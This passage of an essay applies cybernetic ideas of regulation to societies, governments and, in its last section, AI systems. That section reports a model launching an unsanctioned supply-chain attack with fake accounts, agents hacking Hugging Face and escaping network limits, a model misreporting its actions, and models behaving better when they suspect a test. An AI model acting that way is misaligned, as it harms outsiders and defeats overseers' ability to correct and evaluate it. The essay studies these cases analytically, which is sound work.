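Chin and colleagues concede most of the last column. They accept that nobody has authority over humanity as a whole, that it has no stated aims, and that nobody designed a control loop for it. In their account, any goals it has come from what billions of people and their institutions do, through culture, markets and competing ideas. They still think humanity can be in control in their broader sense of setting and achieving goals, and that it has largely been "in the driver's seat". They cite the UN's development goals as a case in which an institution set goals on humanity's behalf.

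Some of these gaps do less damage than others. Nobody designed the cow's temperature regulation, and Friedman's central banks did well without explicit targets. A group can also manage without a chief, as Chin and colleagues show with Nicolas Bourbaki, the pen name of a collective of mathematicians formed in France in the 1930s to rebuild mathematics on rigorous foundations. But Bourbaki's members met regularly to criticise every draft against a shared standard, and what they did next depended on the result. Humanity has no such procedure for its future. The UN's development goals supply a standard and many measurements, but no government is bound to change course when the figures are bad.

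Miller (2014) found a similar problem in the claim, popular among some scientists and philosophers, that "we can control our own evolution". Miller considered four meanings of "we": all living humans taken together, a leader who guides the whole species, each individual acting separately, or a mixture of these that treats future evolution as something like a market. Miller found difficulties with all four and proposed that people should see their role as something other than control, but insisted that how the species handles its technology matters a great deal.

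Each reading has a problem as an account of regulation. Eight billion people don't respond jointly to a disturbance unless something coordinates them. A leader could coordinate them, but no such leader exists. Individuals do respond, and a couple who use genetic screening may well control one outcome for one child, but nobody compares the combined effect of such choices with a goal for the species. On the market reading, the combined effect comes from many exchanges, which may explain why it follows a pattern but doesn't identify anyone who wanted that pattern.

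In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give conditions for a group to count as an agent. An agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how it wants them to be, and the capacity to act on both to bring the world into line with what it wants. This is close to the cybernetic loop. List and Pettit add that the states must be reasonably consistent, which is difficult for groups. Suppose three members of a central bank's committee vote on whether to raise interest rates, and agree that they should do so only if inflation will otherwise stay high and a rise would bring it down.

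| | Will inflation stay high? | Would a rise bring it down? | Raise rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but the majority inconsistently accepts both reasons for raising rates and rejects the conclusion. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can always give complete and consistent results if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, counts all members equally, and settles every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone.

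A committee can escape this problem by giving up one of the conditions, for example by voting only on the two reasons and letting those votes determine the conclusion. It will then raise rates, although two of its three members are against doing so. List and Pettit take such cases to show that a group agent's attitudes can differ from those of its members, so a claim about what the group believes is more than shorthand for what its members believe. They also show that a collection of people becomes an agent only if it has some procedure for keeping its judgements consistent. The committee has one, and the governments that meet under the Montreal Protocol have one for a narrow range of questions. Humanity as a whole has none, so it is not an agent by this standard, even though many of its parts are.

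### Societies as literal cognitive agents

Some systems theorists think this way of looking for agents starts from the wrong units. In *Social systems*, Lenartowicz, Weinbaum and Braathen (2016) argue that social systems are literally cognitive agents. They build on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom a social system consists of communications, not people. Each communication combines three selections: some information, a way of expressing it, and a way of understanding it. Thoughts that a person never expresses aren't part of the system.

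Communications refer to earlier ones, repeat their phrases and answer them. Over time, some communications form a sequence coherent enough to have a boundary, so it matters whether a statement comes from inside or outside it. For example, anyone can say what NASA's motto is, but only a statement that others recognise as NASA's own can settle the question.

Their main evidence is the history of NASA's mission statement. The 2002 version began with understanding and protecting "our home planet". In 2006, after the Bush administration had turned the agency towards missions to the Moon and beyond, a new version left out the planet. NASA scientists objected because they had been citing the old wording to justify research on the Earth's climate. The 2011 version included "stewardship of Earth". Lenartowicz and colleagues interpret these events as a system restoring its own coherence. In their view,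 the 2006 statement clashed with many earlier NASA communications, and further communications followed until the inconsistency was gone.

If they are right, NASA is a regulator of sorts, with political interference as the disturbance and its own coherence as the good set. But one episode is weak evidence. A simpler explanation is that the presidency changed hands in 2009 and the new administration had its own reasons to restore work on the Earth. To show that NASA's coherence brought back the old wording, one would need cases in which the wording returned without any change in outside politics.

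Lenartowicz and colleagues also use "cognitive" more broadly than a reader might expect. They count any process that forms boundaries and distinctions as cognitive, even before there is anyone for whom the distinctions make sense. They don't attribute human experience to social systems, and they accept that human minds still make most of the selections. This broad definition makes it easier to accept that NASA is literally cognitive, but the claim is then much weaker evidence that NASA controls anything. Similarly, letting the observer choose the good set made it easier to call something a regulator, but made the label less informative.

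Even if the whole theory is right, it is little reason for optimism about the future. Such a system maintains the coherence of its own communications, and nothing in the theory makes that good for people. A bureaucracy that blocks every attempt at reform would be an excellent example of such a system. It is also unclear how to extend the theory from organisations to humanity, because the NASA example depends on the difference between NASA's communications and everyone else's, and for humanity as a whole there is no "everyone else".

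### Containing a regulator and being one

A society can regulate one thing without regulating everything else, just as a fish tank's thermostat regulates the temperature of the tank but not of the house. A society with a central bank regulates inflation, at least tolerably, but this leaves open what happens to everything the bank doesn't monitor. The third premise of the argument about humanity's future is that humanity does not regulate that future as a whole. Central banks and the Montreal Protocol do not refute this premise, although the Protocol does refute the stronger claim that humanity is too large and disorganised to regulate anything.

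A society can also be stable without a regulator. Chin and colleagues suggest that much of civilisation's resilience has come from plurality, because its many peoples and institutions fail for unrelated reasons and no single shock brings them all down. A region that grows ten crops will rarely lose its whole harvest to one disease, even if no farmer has thought about the region's food supply. This is buffering, like the thick wall that evens out the temperature. It may have done more for human survival than any regulating body, but it has no goal and no one can increase it at will. It can also disappear unnoticed, for example if every farmer switches to the same profitable crop.

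For a society itself to be a regulator, its parts would have to respond to disturbances in a way that keeps some outcome for the whole within a wanted set. Containing many regulators doesn't guarantee this, because they may have different goals. A well-insulated room might contain a heater set to 22°C and a cooler set to 18°C, each working harder the further the temperature is from its own setting. If they are equally powerful, the room settles at 20°C. Sun through a window will shift the temperature less than it would with either machine alone, so an observer could reasonably say that the room has a regulator set to 20°C.

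Nobody chose 20°C, though, and there is no dial for it. If someone replaces the cooler with one three times as powerful, the room settles at 19°C, which nobody chose either. Much of what looks like a society's steady course may be a similar balance between firms, parties and governments that push in different directions, and it will move when one of them becomes stronger. People who dislike the result can't adjust the balance directly, so they have to get those groups to agree on a target, as governments did in Montreal.

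## Whether government can steer the rest of society

Even a society with no common target may have one part that sets targets for the others. Government is the obvious candidate, because it can pass laws, collect taxes and spend money almost anywhere. Sociologists and economists have given three well-known reasons to think it can't steer the rest of society. They argue that other parts of society don't respond to politics as politicians intend, that no government can know enough, and that people change their behaviour once they see what the government is doing.

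### What steering requires

German political scientists call this kind of deliberate influence *Steuerung*, or steering. In *Politische Steuerung und gesellschaftliche Steuerungsprobleme* (1987), the sociologist Renate Mayntz complained that her colleagues used the word constantly but rarely defined it. Her definition has five parts: a subject that does the steering, an object, a goal, measures, and an idea of how the measures produce their effects. The subject must be a person or organisation that can act, so "the market" does not qualify. The object must be a system that would keep developing if left alone.

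When a government wants less lead in the air and orders oil companies to sell unleaded petrol, the government is the subject, the fuel trade is the object, cleaner air is the goal and the order is the measure. The measure is based on the idea that most of the lead comes from exhaust pipes.

The definition includes failed attempts to steer, such as an order that everyone ignores. Mayntz lists four causes of failure. Officials may not enforce the order, or companies may refuse to obey it. The government may be wrong about the order's effects, for example because the lead comes from a smelter. Or none of the government's instruments may be able to affect the process.

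Steering in this sense requires less than regulation does. Mayntz cites a German encyclopedia that defines *Steuerung* as setting a system's state from outside "without feedback", so a single order that worked the first time would count. To regulate lead, the government would also have to keep measuring the air and change its orders when the readings rose. Mayntz adds that a society steers itself only if a specialised part of it does the steering, and that in practice this part is politics. If she is right, a society whose government can't steer it doesn't steer itself.

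### Luhmann's closed systems

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that social systems consist of communications and that modern society had divided into systems such as the economy, law, science and politics. Each system sorts communications by its own distinction: legal or illegal in law, paying or not paying in the economy, and having power or not having it in politics. A minister's speech about corporate responsibility means nothing in the economy until it affects what somebody pays. Luhmann called such outside events "irritations", which each system turns into information in its own way. According to Mölders's *Irritation Design* (2021), Luhmann expected environmental problems to produce rhetoric in politics, higher prices in the economy and research projects in science. No central authority exists to combine these reactions into a solution.

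Luhmann defined steering as the attempt to reduce a difference, which is very close to the cybernetic idea of control. But he thought a system could work only on differences it had set for itself, according to *魯曼對於政治調控的看法* (2019), a Taiwanese commentary on his essay *Politische Steuerung* (reprinted in 2020). A firm can close the gap between its costs and its budget, but the gap between the economy as it is and the economy politicians want exists only in politics. Luhmann concluded that the political system can steer only itself. He accepted that this has an enormous influence on the rest of society, but denied that the influence is steering. In the essay, he wrote that the answer to whether societies or economies can be steered must be no, but that this only shows the question is badly put.

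The political scientist Fritz Scharpf debated Luhmann at a congress in September 1988. If Luhmann were right, Scharpf said, it would be astonishing that so much works. Oil companies sell unleaded petrol when environmental policy requires it, and German schools introduced the "new mathematics" after politicians intervened and later dropped it. Luhmann could reply that these are cases of influence, but Scharpf complained that he had never made clear where influence stops and steering begins. This matters because if every success counts as influence, no success can count against Luhmann's theory. The cybernetic definition distinguishes the two by whether the government's response offsets the disturbance. By this test, a central bank steers when it raises interest rates in response to rising inflation and so brings inflation back down.

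The same definition also weakens the argument from separate languages. A thermostat and the air in a room have no common language, but the thermostat works because air responds predictably to heat. Scharpf similarly said that nobody has to speculate in currencies to guess how speculators will react to a decision. The people who work in these systems also speak several of their languages. Companies have legal departments, and large research organisations have a commercial director as well as a scientific one. Mayntz observes that a payment isn't a scientific statement, but whether a researcher gets the money affects which scientific statements appear.

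Mayntz argued instead that some fields resist reform because organised groups have the power to defend their interests, as in the German health system. Organisation can also make a field easier to steer, because a ministry can negotiate with a few large associations but not with a million households. Her explanation has the advantage of predicting differences between fields, whereas Luhmann's barrier should separate politics from every other system.

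Luhmann was partly right, though. Scharpf (1991) conceded that when state socialism tried to subject the economy and science directly to political logic, it kept them from doing what they do well. A government can change which activities are profitable, but it can't usefully make businesses base their decisions on what helps the party instead of on profit.

### Opening the economy

By the end of the century, national governments had less power over their economies than in the 1960s. In *Politische Steuerung – Heute?*, a lecture accepting a prize founded in Luhmann's memory, Mayntz and Scharpf (2005) asked whether he had been right after all. They concluded that he was right that governments had lost power but wrong about the cause.

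After the Second World War, Western states fixed their exchange rates, lowered tariffs gradually and restricted the movement of capital across borders. With these protections in place, they learned to smooth out booms and slumps by adjusting spending, taxes and interest rates. That stopped working in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together. Governments then chose to deregulate, privatise and open their economies, beginning in the English-speaking countries. Mayntz and Scharpf consider the removal of capital controls the most important step.

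Suppose investments in a country earn 6 per cent a year and the government takes a third of that in tax, leaving investors with 4 per cent. Abroad they could keep 5 per cent. If capital controls stop them from moving their money, they have to accept the 4 per cent. Without controls, they will move it unless the government lets them keep 5 per cent too, which means taxing no more than a sixth of the return. The government can still set the tax rate, but the highest rate it can charge without driving investors out is half the original one.

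The history supports their explanation. Trade and foreign investment peaked just before the First World War, shrank as governments raised barriers during the Depression, and passed the old peak only at the end of the 1980s. If the economy had simply been closing itself off from politics, trade and investment should not have shrunk. Results also varied between countries, with Austria, Sweden and Germany coping particularly well in the 1970s, and Denmark and the Netherlands in the 1990s. Because what worked depended so much on circumstances, Mayntz and Scharpf don't conclude that governments can generally steer their economies. They compare the countries to yachts racing with unreliable compasses in changing winds, whose crews can still steer.

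All this refutes Luhmann's explanation better than it refutes his pessimism. Governments gave up capital controls deliberately, but they still lost a means of steering the economy, and a single country that restored the controls might lose investment to its neighbours. Mayntz and Scharpf accept that international bodies haven't made up for what national governments gave up. The episode is also a fairly clear example of a loss of control in the cybernetic sense, because governments had regulated the business cycle tolerably well and then lost much of their ability to do it.

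### Hayek and knowledge nobody can collect

Even a government that everyone obeyed would have to know what to order. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could know enough. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which customer would accept a substitute. Millions of people each have a little of it, it soon goes out of date, and most of it is lost when statisticians add up the figures. So nobody can gather it into one regulator's model. Hayek thought that prices coordinate people's decisions instead. In his example, a shortage of tin raises its price, and people use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

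Suppose five workshops each use 20 tonnes of tin a year, and a mine closes, cutting the supply from 100 tonnes to 60. Some workshops can do without tin more easily than others.

| Workshop | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most it would pay for a tonne | $10,000 | $14,000 | $18,000 | $22,000 | $26,000 |
| Tonnes it gets if the price rises | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tonnes it gets if a planner cuts everyone equally | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

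As the workshops compete for tin, the price rises above $14,000 a tonne. A and B switch to something else, and the others use the remaining tin. If each tonne is worth what its user would pay, the workshops lose 20 × $10,000 + 20 × $14,000, or $480,000. A planner who doesn't know what each workshop would pay might cut everyone's tin by 40 per cent, which would cost them 8 × $90,000, or $720,000. The workshops need to know only the price, not why tin is scarce or what the others use it for.

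Hayek compared producers who watch prices to engineers who watch a few dials, which suggests that a market may itself be a kind of regulator. Sellers raise prices when stocks run low and cut them when stocks pile up, which is feedback, and an observer could name "no shortages" as the good set. But like the room with a heater and a cooler that settled at 20°C, the market settles at a point nobody chose. The price also reflects what buyers can afford, so if A makes medical equipment and E makes ornaments for the rich, the tin goes into ornaments. People who live downstream from the smelter have no effect on the price.

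Some planners hoped that computers would solve the problem. *Control*, Milton Mueller's essay on whether cybernetics applies to society, describes two examples. The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that planners could replace markets by solving equations, and he later thought digital technology would give them the tools to do it. In the 1970s, Stafford Beer tried to run Chile's economy from a central computing hub in a project called Cybersyn. The project never collected the data needed even to monitor most of the economy, a failure that Mueller says Hayek could have predicted 30 years earlier.

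Cybersyn is a weak test because a military coup ended it in 1973, after about two years. Lange's proposal shows the difficulty better. A computer could allocate the tin instantly if it had the five figures in the table, but workshop A may not work out what it would pay until the price rises. Every workshop also has a reason to exaggerate its figure if a planner asks for it.

Hayek's argument leaves plenty for governments to do. He thought that competition needs a carefully designed legal framework, and a government can also use a market to reach its own goals. Suppose the tin supply is normal but smelting pollutes a river, and the government wants to cut the use of tin by 40 per cent. It can issue permits for 60 tonnes and let the workshops trade them. A and B will sell their permits or not buy any, and the cut will cost $480,000 instead of $720,000, even though the government knows none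 of the five figures.

Mayntz makes the same distinction. A market that arises on its own coordinates people without steering them, but a government can use market principles to steer. In *Steering*, a later handbook chapter, Mayntz notes that the United States used market instruments to replace regulation in environmental policy and that the European Union still uses them.

If the government also measures the pollution in the river each year and adjusts the number of permits accordingly, it is regulating it. Like a central bank that only has to keep inflation within a band, the government needs much less variety than a planner who decides for every workshop, so it can do this with little knowledge.

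### When people respond to the policy

Governing people differs from controlling a room's temperature with a thermostat because people learn how governments work. Economists ran into this problem with inflation and unemployment. In 1958 A. W. Phillips published figures showing that wages in Britain had risen faster when unemployment was low. By the 1960s many economists took curves based on such figures to mean that a government could choose a little more inflation in return for lower unemployment.

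Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, on the basis of the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour is cheap relative to what firms can charge, and they hire more people. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expected and u the unemployment rate, all in per cent, and suppose that

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ).

Suppose that for years people have expected 2 per cent inflation, while the actual rate has varied between 0 and 4 per cent. A statistician would find 6 per cent unemployment in the years with no inflation, 5 per cent in the years with 2 per cent inflation, and 4 per cent in the years with 4 per cent inflation. Based on these figures, a minister decides to keep inflation at 4 per cent to keep unemployment at 4 per cent. Now suppose instead that people expect whatever inflation they saw the year before.

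| Year | Unemployment if inflation stays at 4% | Inflation needed to keep unemployment at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 5% | 6% |
| 3 | 5% | 8% |
| 4 | 5% | 10% |

The policy works for one year. After that, people expect 4 per cent inflation and set wages accordingly, and unemployment goes back to 5 per cent. To keep unemployment at 4 per cent, the government has to surprise people every year with still higher inflation. If people had understood and believed the policy from the start, it wouldn't have worked even in the first year.

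Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps made this argument in the late 1960s, and Robert Lucas generalised it in 1976. A relationship that economists estimate under one policy may depend on that policy, so they can't safely use it to predict the effects of another. Conant and Ashby's theorem makes the assumption that Lucas questioned, because it treats ψ, the rule that turns states and responses into outcomes, as fixed while the designer tries out different regulators. When the regulated system consists of people, a new regulator may change ψ.

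The 1970s are weaker evidence for the critics than they seem. In the United States, inflation rose from about 1.6 per cent in 1965 to about 9 per cent in 1975, while unemployment rose from 4.5 per cent to about 8.5 per cent. None of the proposed trade-offs between the two had included that combination. But part of the reason was the jump in oil prices, which can raise inflation and unemployment together whatever people expect.

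Policymakers can respond by including expectations in their model, which means treating πᵉ as part of the system's state. A government can then influence the economy by changing what people expect. Suppose inflation is 10 per cent, everyone expects it to stay there, and the central bank wants to bring it down to 2. If people keep expecting last year's rate, the bank can lower inflation by two points a year by keeping unemployment at 6 per cent, which will take four years. If everyone believes its announcement at once, inflation can fall to 2 per cent immediately with no extra unemployment. This is one reason for central banks to announce an inflation target and then defend it.

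A weakness of this reply is that the bank has to know how people form their expectations, which can make the difference between four years of extra unemployment and none. US inflation fell from above 13 per cent in 1980 to about 3 per cent in 1983, but unemployment reached 10.8 per cent in that period, which suggests that few people believed the promise at first. Even if the reply is right, the minister's original plan would not work, because in this model no policy can keep unemployment at 4 per cent without ever-rising inflation, however well the government understands expectations.

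Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. Economists now call this Goodhart's law. If officials limit one kind of bank deposit because it has usually grown in step with spending, banks will offer another kind that the limit doesn't cover. Spending can then rise while the limited deposits stay flat. Similarly, a hospital that has to shorten its waiting list can make the list harder to join instead of treating more patients.

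An indicator can also stop predicting an outcome because the policy is working. As with Friedman's thermostat, money growth will stop predicting inflation if a central bank uses it as a warning and reacts in time. To tell success from failure, officials have to check the goal itself. If inflation is low, the indicator may have lost its predictive value because the bank used it well. If the waiting list shrinks but patients are as ill as ever, the hospital has probably found a way round the target. Officials can then revise the target or watch several indicators at once, but they have to do so at least as fast as other people find new ways round these measures.

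### Many steersmen

Mueller rejects the assumption, made in the arguments so far, that government is a single steersman facing everyone else. In the 1960s the designer Buckminster Fuller described the Earth as a spaceship with a pilot. Mueller replies that many people with different interests and wills steer a society, and that they disagree about who should be in charge as well as where to go. A society also lacks the well-specified objective that a firm is supposed to have, which makes a firm more like a machine. Whatever order a society has emerges from billions of people who cooperate, compete and fight.

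Mayntz's definition already allows for some of this. She points out that calling a government the subject and an industry the object is a choice of viewpoint, because the industry's leaders see themselves as subjects too. They lobby, evade and form counter-strategies. Mölders adds that those who try to control others now expect others to try to control them, and that this could stabilise things as they are, much as the heater and the cooler stabilised the room.

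A government's real goal may differ from its official one. Mayntz (2001), in *Zur Selektivität der steuerungstheoretischen Perspektive*, criticised the theory she had helped to build for assuming that politicians mainly want to solve society's problems, when many want above all to win and keep power. For example, a government that cuts taxes before every election may succeed in keeping its majority while steering the economy badly.

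To let everyone take part, Beer planned to give Chileans a dial at home to show how happy they were with a policy or a televised speech. Mueller asks how turns of the dial would have become law, and whether they would have bound anybody. In cybernetic terms, the scheme had a sensor but nothing that compared the readings with a goal or acted on the difference. Elections do have consequences, but they carry little information. A voter who chooses between two parties every four years sends at most one bit per election about hundreds of policies. Protests, courts, newspapers and lobbyists carry much more information, though not equally for everyone.

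Mueller writes that managers applied cybernetic ideas to single businesses with limited success. His examples of larger failures are attempts to run an entire economy or society, including the projects of Lange and Beer and the Technocracy movement of the 1930s, which wanted engineers to rule. He doesn't include central banks or the Montreal Protocol among these failures, and both show that people with conflicting aims can agree on one target and give somebody the means to pursue it. He still thinks society needs a true cybernetics, which it doesn't yet have. Feedback from the people under control would then also control those in charge.

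### Detailed command and regulation

These arguments rule out very different things.

| Argument | What it rules out, if correct | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Luhmann | Deliberate direction of one social system by another | A government that steers itself and affects others unpredictably |
| Hayek | Central decisions about who makes and uses what | General rules, taxes and limits on totals |
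| Lucas | Policies that work only while people don't expect them | Policies that work when people do expect them |
| Goodhart | Long reliance on one indicator that people can get round | Several indicators, with separate checks on the goal |
| Mueller | Steering a whole society as if it had one pilot and one goal | Regulation of particular things that enough people agree on |

Only Luhmann's argument would rule out regulation altogether, and it is the weakest, because it works only if every success is reclassified as something other than steering. Hayek's argument is very strong against detailed command but weak against a limit on the total. Lucas's argument depends on the goal rather than on how detailed the regulation is. It implies that a government cannot use inflation to keep unemployment permanently low, however lightly it governs, but it does not rule out some other goals.

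Mayntz ended up closer to the pessimists. In *Steering* she calls it an illusion that particular processes can be forcefully guided to a defined end in today's interdependent world. But she also says that smaller attempts at steering remain part of political life, and that the state can still intervene when groups that govern themselves fail to meet political expectations. Because the groups know this, they have a reason to settle their disputes. Government then works somewhat like the cow's reflex against cold blood, as a backup for what the other arrangements miss.

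A reserve of that kind still needs a standard for judging when something has gone wrong. The tin permits work because the goal is a single number, and one authority can set it and measure the result. Inflation and ozone can also be judged by a few numbers. Nobody has found such a number for the future of a whole society, and people who disagree about that future would also disagree about the number.

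## Whether AI systems are regulators, and whether people regulate them

A company that builds an AI model can define what it wants from the model far more exactly than a country can define what it wants from its future. For instance, the company can decide that the model must never attack computers outside its assigned task, and then count how often it does. People's control over a particular AI system is therefore easier to judge than their control over a society. But an AI system that people regulate may also regulate something itself, and it may then counteract their corrections.

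### Answering, acting and training

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model replies "Sydney", the exchange may end there. The user may book the wrong flight, but no feedback loop connects that result to the model, so its next answer to the same question will be no better.

Conant and Ashby's definition of regulation could still include such a model, because a cause-controlled regulator needs only the right response to each disturbance. If questions are the disturbances and correct answers are the good set, a model that answered everything correctly would be a perfect regulator. But a printed multiplication table would also be a perfect regulator for questions about multiplication, so the label doesn't mean much. A long answer can also contain a small feedback loop. Each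 new token depends on the ones before it, so a model that works through a sum in writing can correct a mistake it made a line earlier, although it is only checking its text against more of its own text.

An agent is a model that runs repeatedly and can use tools, such as a program that executes code. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and supplies three tests: 2024 is a leap year, and 2023 and 2100 are not.

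| Attempt | Rule in the code | 2023 | 2024 | 2100 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every year divisible by 4 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Edit the code |
| 2 | The same, except years divisible by 100 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Stop |

This is error-controlled regulation. The agent acts, reads the test results, and edits the code when a test fails. The second rule is wrong about 2000, which was a leap year, but the agent stops because its good set is "all three tests pass", not "the function is right". Adding a special case for 2100 or deleting the third test would also have reached the good set. In Ashby's terms, the programmer is the chooser and the agent is the regulator, so the programmer gets what the tests describe, just as the resident of a house gets the temperature set on the dial.

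In training, the model is on the other side of the loop. A training program shows the model some text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Developers call this error the loss. In the simplest possible case the model has one parameter, *w*, with a best value *w\**, and the loss is ½(w − w\*)². Each step moves *w* against the slope of the loss by a fraction η, the learning rate:

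w(t+1) = w(t) − η·(w(t) − w\*).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − η. The same rule applies to a heater that corrects a fraction *k* of the error in a fresh temperature reading, and in both cases the error grows if the fraction is above 2. Real models have billions of parameters and much more complicated losses, but the training program still repeatedly measures an error and corrects it, so the developer's process is the regulator and the model is the regulated system.

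That loop usually stops when training does. It also corrects only the behaviour that the developer scores, and one correction can affect several kinds of behaviour. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between a model that gives up too easily and one that goes beyond what the user authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than its predecessor but worse at staying within its authorised scope. A furnace that heats two rooms has a similar problem, because enough heat for the cold room makes the other too hot.

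### Goals that an observer attributes

In the framework of Virgo and colleagues, an observer always chooses the good set, so the coding agent counts as a regulator only after someone picks the tests as that set. An observer who instead chose "the function is right for every year" would find that the same agent failed. A system's designer may take the good set from the specification, while a biologist may use it to represent a hypothesis about how an organism evolved.

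If goals are only attributed to AI systems, researchers can study what a system regulates without first settling whether it really wants anything. Experiments can help to show which outcomes its behaviour maintains when something interferes.

A security incident in July 2026 led to such experiments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve data. When its early attempts failed, Mythos 5 turned to a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because it reaches a target through software the target relies on.

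Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools. During a long task, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked about the plan, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it continue instead, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

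An observer who thought Mythos 5 had the goal "avoid harming outsiders" would expect its behaviour to change with the evidence that someone was an outsider, but it didn't. "Complete the task" fits much better, although the explicit order did stop most of the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues also lean towards task completion as the explanation, but say it is difficult to analyse. They warn that their results, which come from cybersecurity challenges, may not carry over to other situations, so the experiments don't show that a single goal explains everything the model does.

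To a system that maintains an outcome against interference, an instruction to stop may be just another disturbance, like an open window to a thermostat. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's review found it very difficult to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack once it had begun. People trying to control such an agent may be like a cooler in a room with a heater, where the result depends on which is stronger.

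### The loop around a release

AI companies have their own feedback loop. Evaluations measure how a model behaves, a release standard defines what is acceptable, and the company can retrain or withhold a model that falls short. GPT-6.1 Astra went through this loop in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But tests found that it was less honest about which actions it had taken, continued without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided not to release it and to work on the safety of later models instead.

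In this case the feedback loop closed, because OpenAI dropped an existing launch plan in response to bad test results. This is better evidence than exists for most central banks. But OpenAI both chose the standard and judged whether the model met it, so it could lower the standard under commercial pressure.

An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, is a less clear case. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the release in August and expanded safety testing because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. AISI also tested the model before its release, and OpenAI still released it. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In the later comparison by Järviniemi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra tried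 to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of simulated runs, against 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

That may have been reasonable. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block this kind of activity, which OpenAI could count on as an extra barrier. The model also wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real network. But an outside evaluator who can only report is like a thermometer that isn't connected to the furnace, and becomes part of a feedback loop only when somebody has to act on the findings.

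A release standard also does nothing about models a company never plans to release. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI didn't know about the hack until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It then paused new model training for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments more strictly. In September another agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Mint reports that the new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models.

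The delay fell from a week to 15 minutes, a factor of nearly 700. This compares only two incidents, and the later one was much milder, but a regulator needs this kind of improvement. Such monitoring is still error-controlled, because it responds to something an agent has already done. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company uses it internally. This check acts before any harm, much as a cow's skin responds to cold air before its blood cools, and monitoring serves as the backup.

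### When the model affects the reading

The result of an AI evaluation can depend on whether the model detects that it is being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which a cybersecurity task gave them an opportunity to attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs. The rate was far lower for two newer Anthropic models, at 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. On these figures alone, Anthropic appeared to have found and corrected the error.

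But the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether they behave as people intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. To see why this matters, suppose that a model never attacks when it suspects a test. Let *s* be the share of runs in which it does suspect one and *a* its attack rate in the others. The evaluator then measures

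measured rate = (1 − s)·a.

The table applies this to Mythos 5 and to two imaginary successors.

| | Suspects a test (*s*) | Attack rate otherwise (*a*) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 2% | 61% | 60% |
| Successor that behaves better | 2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Successor that is more suspicious | 99.5% | 61% | 0.3% |

Both successors get the same score in the evaluation, but one of them would be about as dangerous as Mythos 5 whenever it didn't suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. On these assumptions, suspicion could explain the whole drop only if it were almost universal, so better alignment probably explains some of it. But evaluators can count only the suspicions that a model writes down or admits to when asked. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 identified the test rose from 2 to 45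 per cent when evaluators asked it afterwards what the test was for.

Low scores can have other causes too. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code either, but in its reasoning it mainly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might overcome the obstacles, and the rate did rise in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Bad results are easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating them as important evidence of misalignment even when a model has written that its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 wrote that a real person was simulated.

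Training makes the problem worse. If a company keeps adjusting its models until the measured rate falls, it may be making them better at recognising tests, and the loop would look successful whether or not their behaviour had improved. This is a version of Goodhart's law, though the hospital staff who shorten a waiting list know what they are doing, and in this case perhaps nobody knows that the measure has become misleading.

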